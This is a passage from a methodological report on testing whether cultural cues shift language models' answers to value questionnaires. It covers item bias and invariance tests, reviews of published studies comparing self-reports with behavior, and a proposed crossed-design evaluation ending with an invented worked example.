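Item A has no bias. Its average is two points higher under the Egyptian cue only because more of the Egyptian personas are traditional. Item B has uniform bias because the Egyptian cue raises the answer by one point at every level of tradition. Item C has non-uniform bias, which varies with the level of tradition, because under the Egyptian cue answers no longer depend on how traditional the persona is. Yet item C has the smallest difference in overall averages, so an evaluator who ranked the items by that difference would place it below item A, which has no bias.

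The same test can be written as a regression:

x = β₀ + β₁t + β₂g + β₃tg + e

Here x is the answer, t is the matching score, and g is 0 for the Swedish cue and 1 for the Egyptian cue. If tradition is coded −1, 0 and 1, β₂ is 1 for item B and β₃ is −2 for item C. In the factor model, uniform bias is a difference in intercepts, and non-uniform bias is a difference in loadings.

The test depends on the matching score, which comes from anchor items that must themselves be free of bias. If the Egyptian cue raised scores on all the anchor items by a point, Egyptian personas would be less traditional than the Swedish personas they were matched with, and unbiased items would appear to be biased downward. Short anchor sets add a problem that Sočan described for human respondents. When scores contain a lot of error, equal scores don't guarantee equal expected latent values, so the test may flag an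 item that works equally well in both groups.

### Item bias in translated maths and knowledge tests

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applies this method to 102 models on the mathematics problems and 103 on the knowledge test, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models are the respondents, and their ability replaces the latent value. The probability that a model answers an item correctly is

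P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

The researchers estimated the items' difficulties separately in each language and ranked the items by difficulty. They used the quarter of the items whose rank varied least between languages as anchors, which was 63 of the 250 mathematics problems. If the anchors were on average 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English, the researchers would attribute this 0.8 to the language in general. A problem that was 2.0 units harder in Swahili would then have an item-specific shift of 1.2.

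The tested mathematics problems shifted by an average of 1.14 units in one direction or the other. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem in English, a shift of that size makes its chance about 24% or 76% in the other language. On average, 48.3% of the tested problems were biased, with a range of 34% to 63% across languages. That average excludes the 63 anchor problems, and if none of those are biased, the share for the whole test is about 36%. On the knowledge test, the average was 31.8%, and the range was wider, from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili.

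Test items can keep their order of difficulty across languages and still be biased, because the distances between them can change. In the knowledge test, items in scientific subjects kept their order better than items in other subjects. But science, technology, engineering and mathematics also had the largest share of biased items, 45.1%, compared with 23.5% for the humanities.

The researchers tested only for uniform bias. To test for non-uniform bias, they would have needed anchors that separate strong models from weak ones equally well in every language, but this property varied too much across languages for any item to qualify. For the mathematics problems, agreement between languages on this property was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.53 for difficulty. The reported rates may therefore miss items that work like item C.

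Value items are harder to match on than mathematics problems. A mathematics problem has the same correct answer in Swahili as in English, so a bilingual reader can check whether a translated anchor is still equivalent, but a statement about family customs has no correct level of agreement to check against. The mathematics test also has 250 items, and a hundred models differ widely in how many they solve. Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire has only about two items per value, so testing one of them would leave a single anchor.

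An evaluator still needs to test anchor items on the model, even if they work well in human surveys. Items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality are among those that have worked best with people, but models refuse to answer some of them. Earlier work on a depression questionnaire also found that the items that showed gender bias in people were not the ones that showed it in simulated personas.

### Raw differences between languages

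Most studies of translated psychological questionnaires report only the raw difference in scores between languages. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 777 questions from 21 questionnaires in eight languages. It compared each language with English on 112 subscales and expressed the differences as a percentage of the maximum score. On 43 subscales, the difference reached at least 5%, and the largest was 20.2%. On a five-point scale, 5% is a quarter of a point, about the average difference that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found between Lithuanian and English.

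The models scored higher in Arabic on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love, and this difference, 20.2%, was the largest. Interest in religious activities was also 6.7% higher in Arabic. Together, the two results fit a shift toward religiosity better than either would alone. They also fit a more ordinary explanation, that religious wording in Arabic leads the models toward religious texts and their phrasing, whatever the item is supposed to measure.

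Differences near 5% are much less convincing. Xie and colleagues added a short role-play instruction to reduce refusals, and in English that instruction alone changed 26 of the 112 subscales by 4% or more. Each subscale also had seven chances to reach 5%, one for each language. The researchers used machine translation and checked only a sample by hand, so faulty translations may explain some of the differences.

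*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports a similar comparison from 2026, in which nine models answered seven questionnaires five times each in English and Chinese. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on fairness. The differences were concentrated in some of the items. The researchers rightly don't call these differences DIF. Their data are equivalent to having only the bottom row of the table in the invented example above, where even the unbiased item A differs by two points.

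Respondents could hardly have been matched on a latent value with these data. The 90 completed sets of questionnaires came from nine models whose answers barely changed between repeats, so there were in effect only nine respondents. That is too few to sort into levels of that value and compare within each level.

Unanswered items also make scale scores harder to compare between languages. After up to five attempts, the models had given no valid answer to 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2 the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. The researchers calculated each scale score from whichever items had answers, so a score can differ between languages even if no answer changes. Suppose a model answers six loyalty items in Chinese with 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 2.5. If it gives the same first three answers in English and declines the rest, its average is 4. Loyalty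 was among the scales with the most missing answers, 26.7%, so its apparent shift between languages should be checked for this effect. The item-by-item comparison avoids the problem because it uses only items that a model answered in both languages.

### Whether a population shares one set of answers

DIF tests and factor models assume that people within a country disagree. Another problem with a prompt such as "answer as a Japanese person" is that there may be no typical Japanese answer on some subjects.

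Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory to find out whether a group shares one set of answers that nobody knows in advance. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied it to World Values Survey answers from ten countries. Consensus analysis starts from correlations between respondents across items, whereas a factor model starts from correlations between items across respondents. If one pattern of answers explains most of the agreement between respondents, the group has a consensus. Respondents who follow the pattern closely get a high "competence" score, and the estimated consensus is an average of everyone's answers weighted by competence.

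Pothugunta and Lalor ran this analysis on people and on ten models, each answering under six prompts. They compared people with models for five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan, and five with more, such as Malaysia. The table gives the share of items on which the models' consensus answer matched the people's, and how much more of the variation a single pattern explained among models than among people.

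| Topic | Match, less diverse countries | Match, more diverse countries | Extra agreement among models, less diverse | Extra agreement among models, more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Ethical norms | 0.50 | 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.31 | −0.03 |

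On religion and corruption, the models' answers mostly matched the human consensus but exaggerated how widely people share it. On science and technology, their answers matched one another but differed from people's. In the language experiment, two of the three World Values Survey items on which model answers correlated worst with people's were also about science. An evaluator who took agreement among several models as a sign of accuracy would be misled on this topic.

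Some of the extra agreement comes from the design, because each model contributed six sets of answers that probably resembled one another. If the six were identical, the measure would be up to about 0.1 higher for the models than for people, even if different models agreed no more than different people do. The largest figures in the table are well above 0.1. Several topics not shown here had differences between 0.03 and 0.09, which could be due to the repeated prompts alone.

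Pothugunta and Lalor's version of the method can also make a divided population look united. Suppose half of a country answers four items with 1, 10, 1 and 10, and the other half with 10, 1, 10 and 1. Each respondent's answers correlate at 1 with those of their own half and at −1 with those of the other. A single pattern explains all the variation, and the two halves get scores of equal size but opposite sign. Pothugunta and Lalor drop the signs, so everyone would count as fully competent and the consensus would be 5.5 on every item, an answer that nobody gave. Real survey answers are rarely so polarized, but an evaluator should check the signs before calling a strong pattern a consensus.

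A factor model would fit this divided country very well, because the four items are perfectly correlated. It would place the two halves at opposite ends of one latent value, with an average in the middle. A language model that answered 5 to every item would match that average without representing anyone in the country. Consensus analysis would reveal the division if the signs were kept. But it can't replace an invariance test, because if a poor translation led everyone in a country to misread an item in the same way, the analysis would record their matching answers as a consensus.

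### Personas that state values instead of a country

When a prompt gives only a country's name, the model has to infer the values of the people there. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested whether the name alone is too little information. They turned individual respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into short descriptions of each person's values. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, then answered other World Values Survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the answers for each country. They used nine countries at the edges of the map, such as Ghana, Japan and Sweden, plus the United Kingdom.

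When Gemma 4 31B was given only a country's name, its answers moved toward that country's position on the map but consistently stopped short of it. The value personas predicted a country's average answers better than the country's name did for most combinations of model and country. They also did better than personas built from age, education and similar facts. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts had done worst.

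The comparison favors the value personas because they give the model real answers from the same people whose other answers it has to predict. Someone who accepts abortion probably accepts divorce too, and a model can predict this without any information about Ghana. The result still shows that the models had learned usable patterns in how values go together, and that a country's name alone often failed to elicit the right values.

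The answers were still less varied than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also moves the average. If a model chooses the options 1 to 4 with probabilities of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, its average answer is 3.70. Doubling the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.06, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.56, and the average falls to 3.25. An evaluator could mistake this for a value shift. Abels and colleagues therefore adjusted the probabilities to increase the spread while keeping the average the same. The variety of the adjusted answers was much closer to that of people's answers.

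Abels and colleagues also added the person's nationality to each type of persona. This changed the accuracy of the demographic personas a lot, but that of the value personas only modestly. The modest change is close to what measurement invariance predicts, since a group label should add nothing once the latent value is known. But a small change in accuracy doesn't prove that the answers stayed the same, because a label could raise some answers and lower others with little effect on the average error.

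An evaluator could check each item for this by giving the model the same value persona twice, labelled Swedish the first time and Egyptian the second. Because the stated values are the same, a change in the answer to only one item would suggest item bias. Changes across several related items would be harder to interpret, because the persona descriptions cover only the subjects on the map and the model may use the nationality label to fill in the rest.

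## Evidence from behaviour and other outside checks

If an Egyptian cue really makes a model express more attachment to tradition, the change should also appear when the model isn't rating statements. For example, when the model advises a student whose parents oppose her choice of career, it should give the parents' wishes more weight under the Egyptian cue than under a Swedish one. Welzel judged human scales by outside evidence of this kind. An evaluator can collect such evidence from a language model herself, under any cue she chooses.

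Most researchers who compare questionnaire scores with behavior don't vary the cultural prompt. They test whether models with higher scores behave differently from models with lower ones. These comparisons can't show whether an item changes meaning under an Egyptian prompt, but they do indicate how much a model's score can predict about its behavior.

### Comparisons with no change of culture

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about the habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, so that a poor result could not be blamed on concepts borrowed from human psychology. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times, and 100 of the items formed five reliable scales. Contreras also collected 2,500 of the models' replies to everyday requests. He had 151 people rate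 300 of these replies on the five qualities the scales measure, and three language models rate all 2,500.

Errors in the ratings weaken any correlation with them. If reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't error, then

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliabilities were close to 1 for the self-descriptions and 0.31 to 0.62 for the human ratings, which gives the limits in the last column.

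| Quality | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges | Highest possible with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where people and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' own answers did not predict those judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Self-described verbosity matched the human ratings better, though with 25 models the correlation's margin of error still includes zero. It also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model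 wrote.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, studied values instead of habits. They gave 5,144 situations, from family conflicts to decisions about deploying AI, to 35 configurations of openly available models. Each configuration rated prewritten responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them presented in both orders, and wrote a short answer. It also completed Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. The researchers ranked Schwartz's ten values by how strongly they appeared in each kind of answer and compared the rankings.

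| Rankings compared | Median rank correlation | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | 17 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 | 17 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 | 17 |
| Schwartz's questionnaire and free text | 0.04 | 14 |

Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap between the first three correlations and the last, which seems to count against the questionnaire. Software identified the values in both the free text and the ready-made responses, whereas the questionnaire has its own scoring key. If the software tended to find benevolence in most texts, benevolence would rank high in every profile it produced, and the first three correlations would be too high. The software also found no value in 47% of the free answers, and its results for single answers correlated at only 0.31 with those of another scoring method.

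A comparison done without such software gave a better result. Among the 17 configurations with enough data, the typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. A model's ratings can therefore predict its choices between the same responses, even if a general value questionnaire does little to predict what it will write.

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, looked for a link between value scores and behaviour within single models. They had 21 models, all now old, play characters from Tolkien's books. After a short conversation on an unrelated topic such as chess, each character answered Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire or decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar. In the most stable models, characters who scored high on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored high on power and achievement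 gave less, as Schwartz's theory predicts. But even for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, one of the best models, the correlations stayed below 0.3.

Much of that weakness comes from unstable answers. When the conversation topic changed, the rankings of Mixtral's characters on a given value correlated at only 0.43, and the rankings of their donations at 0.31. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, the highest possible correlation between values and donations is √(0.43 × 0.31), or about 0.37. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, since Kovač and colleagues compared values and donations after the same topic. Still, a correlation below 0.3 is weak evidence that the characters' values and actions diverge.

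### Comparisons that change the cue

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, gave seven models 132 scenarios, one for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. Each model stated how far it agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory. In a separate task, it chose between two actions for each value, one in line with the value and one against it. The statement and the action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

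The country results use F1, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1 that here counts only the cases where a model rejected the value in at least one task. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. F1 can differ between countries even when the number of conflicts is the same. Suppose the two tasks conflict in 15 of 100 cases for each of two countries. If the model rejects the value in both tasks 25 times for one country and 10 times for the other, the F1 scores are 0.77 and 0.57.

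A bigger limitation is that the study measures agreement within each country, whereas a value shift is a change between countries. A model that praised honesty and chose the honest action in all 12 countries would get a perfect score without shifting. The actions also differ between countries, so a change in a model's choices may come from the actions it was given. This could explain why "choosing own goals" had the largest gap of any value for GPT-4o-mini in the Philippines but only a small one in the United States. Item bias in the value statement could explain it equally well.

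Shen, Singh and colleagues (a different Shen) tested cultural cues and actions separately in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025). In the first test, they put World Values Survey questions to models with and without personas from six countries, including Egypt, and read the answers in three ways. The personas had little effect when they took the answer from the text a model generated. In the second test, models rated actions in everyday scenarios, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the models' values, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 according to *GYROval*. This test had no country personas, so it can't show whether actions shift along with survey answers.

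*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* comes closer, because it compares a questionnaire with open-ended answers under the same kind of cue. Cultural role-play made commercial models' answers more like people's on Hofstede's survey, but not consistently in open-ended answers. The survey alone would therefore have overstated the effect of role-play. The personas also resembled some groups within a country more than others. A model might therefore portray one kind of person in the survey and another in free text, which would weaken the match between the two sets of answers even without item bias.

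In the bachelor's thesis *Exploring the Value-Action gap*, Lakerveld (2026) used personas that list positions on religion, trust and similar subjects without naming a country. Six open models stated how much they agreed with a value and picked one of six actions in a moral dilemma. For Qwen3.6 27B, the average distance between statement and action was 0.64 without a persona and 0.38 with moderate personas, out of a maximum of 2.

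Moderate answers reduce this distance even when a statement and an action conflict. On a scale from −1 to 1, mild agreement (0.2) and a mildly opposing action (−0.2) are 0.4 apart, while strong agreement (1) and a mildly supportive action (0.2) are 0.8 apart, although only the first pair conflicts. With moderate personas, Gemma 4 31B's distance fell, but its statements and actions also pointed in the same direction less often. Personas that combined traditional and secular views, as many real people do, reduced the distance less, and for GPT-OSS 20B they increased it from 0.56 to 0.65.

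### Checking whether a persona has taken hold

Some researchers use a value questionnaire as a check before they study behavior. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) did so for 19 national personas in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. Under each persona prompt, the models completed Schwartz's 57-item survey, which is older than the portrait questionnaires. The researchers ranked seven cultural orientations, such as hierarchy and egalitarianism, by the persona's scores and compared the ranking with that of real people in the persona's country.

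As with invariance tests, a model that ignores the cue can do well on this check if people in most countries rank the seven orientations similarly. A ranking within one country also can't show that an Egyptian persona values hierarchy more than a Danish one. Sharma and colleagues say that the check verifies value alignment, not "behavioral fidelity".

The main experiment used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a personal conflict. GPT-4o rewrote each post so that only the genders changed. Models blamed the poster more often when the other person was a woman. Three of the four models did so for all 19 personas under all three versions of the persona prompt.

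Earlier research found that people tend to judge women more favorably than men, but less so in more gender-equal societies. The personas showed no such clear pattern. Their stated values may have changed without affecting their judgments, but the posts came from a largely Western forum, and blame in such disputes may be a poor measure of attitudes to gender equality.

### What a weak correlation can mean

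The questionnaire may be the problem. Contreras wrote some items as direct statements and others as short scenarios about the same habits. The 25 models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, so at most one of the rankings can be a good guide to behavior.

Behavioral tasks can also have item bias. In a scenario that Shen, Singh and colleagues used to test the importance of family, a couple either takes in elderly parents or looks for an assisted living facility. Under an Egyptian cue, a model might choose the first option because it assumes that such facilities are rare.

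Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the ten ideas behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into dilemmas. The one for the importance of religion, for example, was about a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. To check the dilemmas, they had 65 Vietnamese respondents answer both these and the survey questions. The respondents' answers to the two were significantly related for six of the ideas. The other four may need better dilemmas or a larger sample. The holiday dilemma may not measure religiousness well, since a devout member of a religious minority might welcome elective holidays.

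Too little variation also lowers correlations. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B gave five of Schwartz's ten values the top score of 6.00. These scores can't predict which of the five will be most prominent in the model's writing. Behavior can be just as uniform. Sharma and colleagues left one model out of their comparison of cultures because it almost never blamed the author of a post.

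A real gap between stated and acted values is likely only when these explanations fail. People have such gaps too, as when someone worried about the climate flies on holiday. The guardedness result is a good candidate for a real gap, because the models' answers were consistent and observers could see the behavior clearly. But guardedness is a habit rather than a value, and nobody has shown a comparable gap for a value when the cultural prompt changes.

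### Why a strong correlation is not decisive

Suppose a model associates Egypt with obedience to parents, so an Egyptian cue raises its scores on the tradition items and also makes it advise students to follow their parents' wishes. Across 20 countries, the scores and the advice could correlate almost perfectly. Yet among the Egyptian personas, those who score high on tradition might be no more likely than the others to give that advice. The correlation across countries would then come from the country's name affecting both measures, not from a link between a persona's own attachment to tradition and its behavior.

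Personas that state values directly have a similar weakness, because the model can follow the same statement in both tasks. Agreement between the tasks is then weak evidence that the items measure the same thing when the prompt gives only a nationality.

Response bias can also produce agreement. A model that tends to choose the first option in both tasks will seem consistent if the first option is always the traditional one. In *STONIC*, the order of the options affected the choices of all 18 configurations that had enough valid answers to test.

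AI judges can also share a bias with the model. In Contreras's study, the models' self-descriptions on responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant in a single test, so it may not replicate. But a researcher who relied only on AI judges would have concluded that the models described themselves fairly accurately.

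A model may also be consistent for reasons unrelated to its values. When Chetvergov and colleagues offered models a choice between their own earlier answer and a ready-made one, all 17 configurations with adequate data preferred their own, with a median preference of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. Models often chose their own answer even when the values in their free answers differed from those in their other choices, perhaps because they favor text in their own style.

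### Value directions in a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for a value inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a value may correspond to a direction, a particular pattern of change in those numbers. Dang and colleagues estimated such directions from pairs of texts that describe the same dilemma but end in opposite choices:

direction = average of (activity for the secular choice − activity for the traditional choice)

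The researchers then added a multiple of this direction to the model's internal activity while it worked on new dilemmas. If the direction represents the value, the model's choices should become more secular. Pushing a model along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map also moved it along the other. They point out that the two axes are also correlated in people.

Their experiment appears to be the closest existing test of whether one direction works under different culture cues. They used three small models with personas from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. In one version, they estimated the direction without mentioning a country and applied it to the personas. In the other, they re-estimated it under each persona prompt.

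This tests whether a general direction is still useful once the prompt names a country, but not whether it has equal effects everywhere. Dang and colleagues chose the strength of the push to bring the model close to the target country's position on the map. The direction could have half as much effect on the Vietnamese persona as on the Danish one, which would correspond to unequal loadings, and a stronger push could hide the difference.

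Intercepts are even harder to check this way. Suppose a Vietnamese cue adds the same amount c to the internal activity for every text. The estimated direction stays the same, because

(secular activity + c) − (traditional activity + c) = secular activity − traditional activity

The model's position along the direction may still have moved, and we can't tell from the calculation whether the value shifted or the cue had an effect unrelated to the value.

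Research on prompt language has the same limitation. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated value directions in 16 languages and three model families. It found that directions from a model's dominant language could control its behavior in other languages. The languages therefore share part of the representation, but the same position along a direction need not lead to the same answer in every language.

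A direction may not even carry over from one set of situations to another. In a study that did not vary culture, Chetvergov and colleagues trained simple formulas to predict a model's answers from its internal activity. The formulas for ratings worked well on new sets of situations, but the formulas for choices did worse than a baseline with shuffled labels.

No published study appears to have tested whether the same position along a value direction goes with the same answer under different culture cues. *The Culture Within* (2026) could supply material for such a test. It turns descriptions of countries' social norms into scenarios with two possible responses and labels the norms with Schwartz's values. A researcher could estimate the direction for tradition from one country's scenarios, then check whether it predicts a model's choices in another country's scenarios equally well and without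 a constant error.

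## How an evaluation can separate the three explanations

A shift in a model's answers can have more than one possible cause even if it passes an invariance test, persists when the wording changes or matches the model's behavior, so an evaluator needs to combine these checks. Social scientists usually don't combine checks when they measure things with language models. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurement tasks from 27 articles in eight leading journals. Researchers reported no validation for 8 of the tasks and only one kind for 28. Most of the tasks involved labelling text, and only three simulated survey respondents, so the figures are a rough guide to work on values.

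Researchers have already used each statistical test in the following procedure. The order of the steps, the paired control cues and the rules on what to report are original to this report, and nobody has tried the procedure as a whole.

### Crossing cues with items and wordings

In a crossed design, the evaluator presents every item under every culture cue, in every wording and with the answer options in both orders. Prompts compared across two cues then differ only in the cue. Half of the items should be reverse-keyed, so that each cue appears equally often with both keyings.

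Published studies usually don't test every combination of the factors they vary. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* uses temperature 1.0 and up to 20 answers per questionnaire item when prompting for a culture's shared values, but temperature 0.2 and a single answer when simulating an individual respondent. Temperature alone can change an average score, so a difference between the two sets of results is hard to attribute to the prompts.

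Country and language are the hardest pair to separate. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses up to four conditions per country to separate them, but can't do so for Nigeria, because English is also the study's language for that country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* pairs Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which at least allows comparisons between countries within one language. A fully crossed design would present both the Swedish and the Egyptian cue in Swedish, Arabic and English.

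*GYROval* is probably the closest existing design, but each of its scenarios appears in only one role and with the options in one order.

A fully crossed design with four cues, 24 items, ten wordings and two option orders needs 1,920 prompts for each persona, or 576,000 for 300 personas. To reduce this number, the evaluator can randomly choose two of the 20 combinations of wording and order for each persona and use the same two under all four cues. The total falls to 57,600, and the evaluator can still compare prompts that differ only in the cue.

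If money is short, she should cut repeats before option orders. *GYROval* cites a study by Wang and colleagues that compared these two uses of the same budget for AI judges. Varying the order gave slightly higher agreement than extra repeats, with 62.5% versus 60.9% for GPT-4 and 58.7% versus 55.6% for ChatGPT.

### Control cues

A control cue is an instruction that resembles the cultural one but contains no cultural information. Without one, the evaluator can't tell whether the answers changed because the prompt named Egypt or would have changed with any added identity.

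*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) builds its controls from conversations with slots for cultural details. It fills every slot with a neutral expression, so the control keeps the structure of the cultural versions. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a generic persona without a nationality and averages over synonyms such as "average" and "typical". One of its descriptions, "world citizen", is less neutral.

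Even a neutral persona is not a culture-free baseline, because models tend to give Western answers by default. If a Swedish cue barely changes the answers from the control, the model's default answers may already resemble those it would give for Sweden, or the model may not be using the cue.

A pair of control cues avoids this problem. The evaluator could tell the model to answer as a person whose house number is even, and then as one whose house number is odd. The true gap in values between these two groups should be close to zero, so any larger gap in the model's scores shows how big a difference the procedure can produce by accident. If that gap is 0.3 points, a 0.3-point gap between the Egyptian and Swedish cues is not evidence of a cultural effect. Several such pairs would give a better estimate than one.

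### A model for the answers

Before analysis, the evaluator rescores the reverse-keyed items, so that on a scale from 1 to 7 an answer of x becomes 8 − x. She can then write the answer to an item under one cue and in one wording as

y = μ + I + W + IW + C + CI + CW + CIW + e

where μ is the overall average and the other terms are departures from it.

| Term | Meaning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
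| I, W, IW | Differences between items and wordings that are the same under every cue | None, since they cancel when she compares cues |
| C | Average effect of the cue | Candidate value shift |
| CI | Extra effect of the cue on one item | Candidate item bias |
| CW | Extra effect of the cue in one wording | Prompt artifact |
| CIW | Extra effect on one item in one wording | Prompt artifact limited to that item |
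| e | Variation between repeats | Noise |

Option order works like another kind of wording and has its own interactions with the cue. If personas are the respondents, the analysis also needs a term for differences between them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* applies the same structure to benchmarks, with AI systems, items and judges, and runs each combination three times. An evaluator needs repeated runs here too, to separate CIW from e.

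The average effect C is only a candidate value shift because it can also contain response bias and item bias. If the cue raises every raw answer by b, and p is the share of reverse-keyed items, then

C = value shift + (1 − 2p) × b + average item bias

When half of the items are reverse-keyed, b drops out of C and appears in CI as a regular difference between forward and reverse-keyed items. The evaluator has to remove this difference before treating the rest of CI as item bias. Balanced keying does not remove the average item bias from C.

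CI is only possible evidence of item bias. A value shift moves items with high loadings more than items with low ones, and this difference adds to CI even if no item is biased. A scalar invariance test accounts for the loadings, which is one reason to run it when the data allow.

### The order of work

The evaluator first writes down the claim she wants to test and what she will treat as the respondent. Personas are suitable respondents for the claim "The model portrays Egyptians as more attached to tradition than Swedes" because it is about portrayed values. She also decides whether the claim covers only the items and wordings she used or others like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) makes this distinction for accuracy benchmarks. The margin of error is narrower for a model's score on a fixed set of questions than for an estimate of its score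 on all similar questions.

She then counts refusals for each item under each cue before calculating any averages. Desai and colleagues found that one research team discarded material that had triggered a content filter, and another kept asking the model until it gave a number. Either practice could hide a difference in refusals between cues.

At the same stage, she checks how the answers are spread across the options. A model that answers 4 to every item on a balanced seven-point scale gets a score of 4 under every cue. Sühr and colleagues (2026) point out that people's average scores are also often near the midpoint, so such a model's scores can look human.

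The evaluator next measures the noise, because there is little point in explaining a gap no larger than the noise. This means calculating the gap separately for each wording, each option order and each control pair. Tone needs particular care because, in the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, both the friendly and the combative prompts moved the average model toward self-expression and secular values. If the Swedish prompt were friendlier than the Egyptian one, tone alone could produce the difference most evaluators expect.

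For rating scales, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* varies the order by presenting each portrait once with "very much like me" first and once with it last. For two-option items, *GYROval* recommends measures that don't need a correct answer, such as how often the model's choice changes when the options swap places. Reversing the order still leaves some superficial differences in place, such as length. In *GYROval*, the first option averaged 68 characters and the second averaged 73.

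The evaluator estimates response bias before testing invariance, because an increase in agreement can pass an invariance test when all of a scale's items are keyed in the same direction. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects two errors in an earlier audit's estimate of response bias. The models' answers to 13 reverse-keyed items had not been rescored, although people's answers had. The audit had also measured agreement by subtracting the reverse-item average from the forward-item average, which measures the trait instead. After these corrections, an apparent shift in agreement for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 1.29 to 0.21 standard deviations. The audit seems to be the study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, which also had 68 items and 37 models, so some of their results on attitudes to change may need revising.

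An evaluator can run the invariance tests if she has several hundred varied personas, at least four items for the value, and answers spread over most of the options. If not, she can still examine the gap for each item. An item whose gap differs clearly from the others may be biased, and she can test it by matching personas on the remaining items. If she drops a biased item, she has to estimate the response bias again because the item distorted the earlier estimate.

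Human data can help explain an unusual item if the evaluator first subtracts each item's average over all countries. Otherwise the model's answers may seem to match people's only because nearly everyone rates family as important. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) shows how little of the match can remain after this subtraction when a model imitates individuals. Its main prompt, which included a full persona, recovered only 4.4 percentage points of the variance in people's answers, compared with 0.6 for an empty persona. Country averages may be easier to reproduce, but a model could also seem to match them only because of the item averages.

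The evaluator should measure behavior last, because it takes a lot of work and she first needs to know which score to compare it with. She should check whether behavior changes between the cues and whether personas with higher scores behave differently from those with lower scores under the same cue.

A failure at one step doesn't make the whole evaluation worthless. It limits what she can claim.

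| Problem | What the evaluator may still report |
|---|---|
| Refusals differ between the cues | Refusal rates, and the gap on items answered under both cues |
| Nearly all answers fall on one option | That the answers barely varied, with no conclusion about loadings |
| The gap is no larger than the gap between control cues | The range of gaps, with no finding about the countries |
| The gap changes sign between wordings | The gap for each wording, with no overall direction |
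| The scale has no reverse-keyed items | A difference in answers, which may be a difference in agreement |
| Metric invariance holds but scalar invariance fails | Differences between cues in how the value relates to other variables, such as age |
| A few items are biased | The estimated value shift with and without those items |
| Most items seem biased | The gap for each item, and how it compares with people's answers |
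| Behavior does not change | A shift in questionnaire answers only |

### An invented data set, from raw averages to verdict

In this invented example, 300 personas answer four items about tradition on a scale from 1 to 7. Each persona answers as a Swede and as an Egyptian, each time in both a formal and an informal wording. Items A, B and C are forward-keyed, item D is reverse-keyed, and all four have the same loading. The table shows the raw averages over both option orders.

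| Item | Swedish cue, formal | Egyptian cue, formal | Swedish cue, informal | Egyptian cue, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
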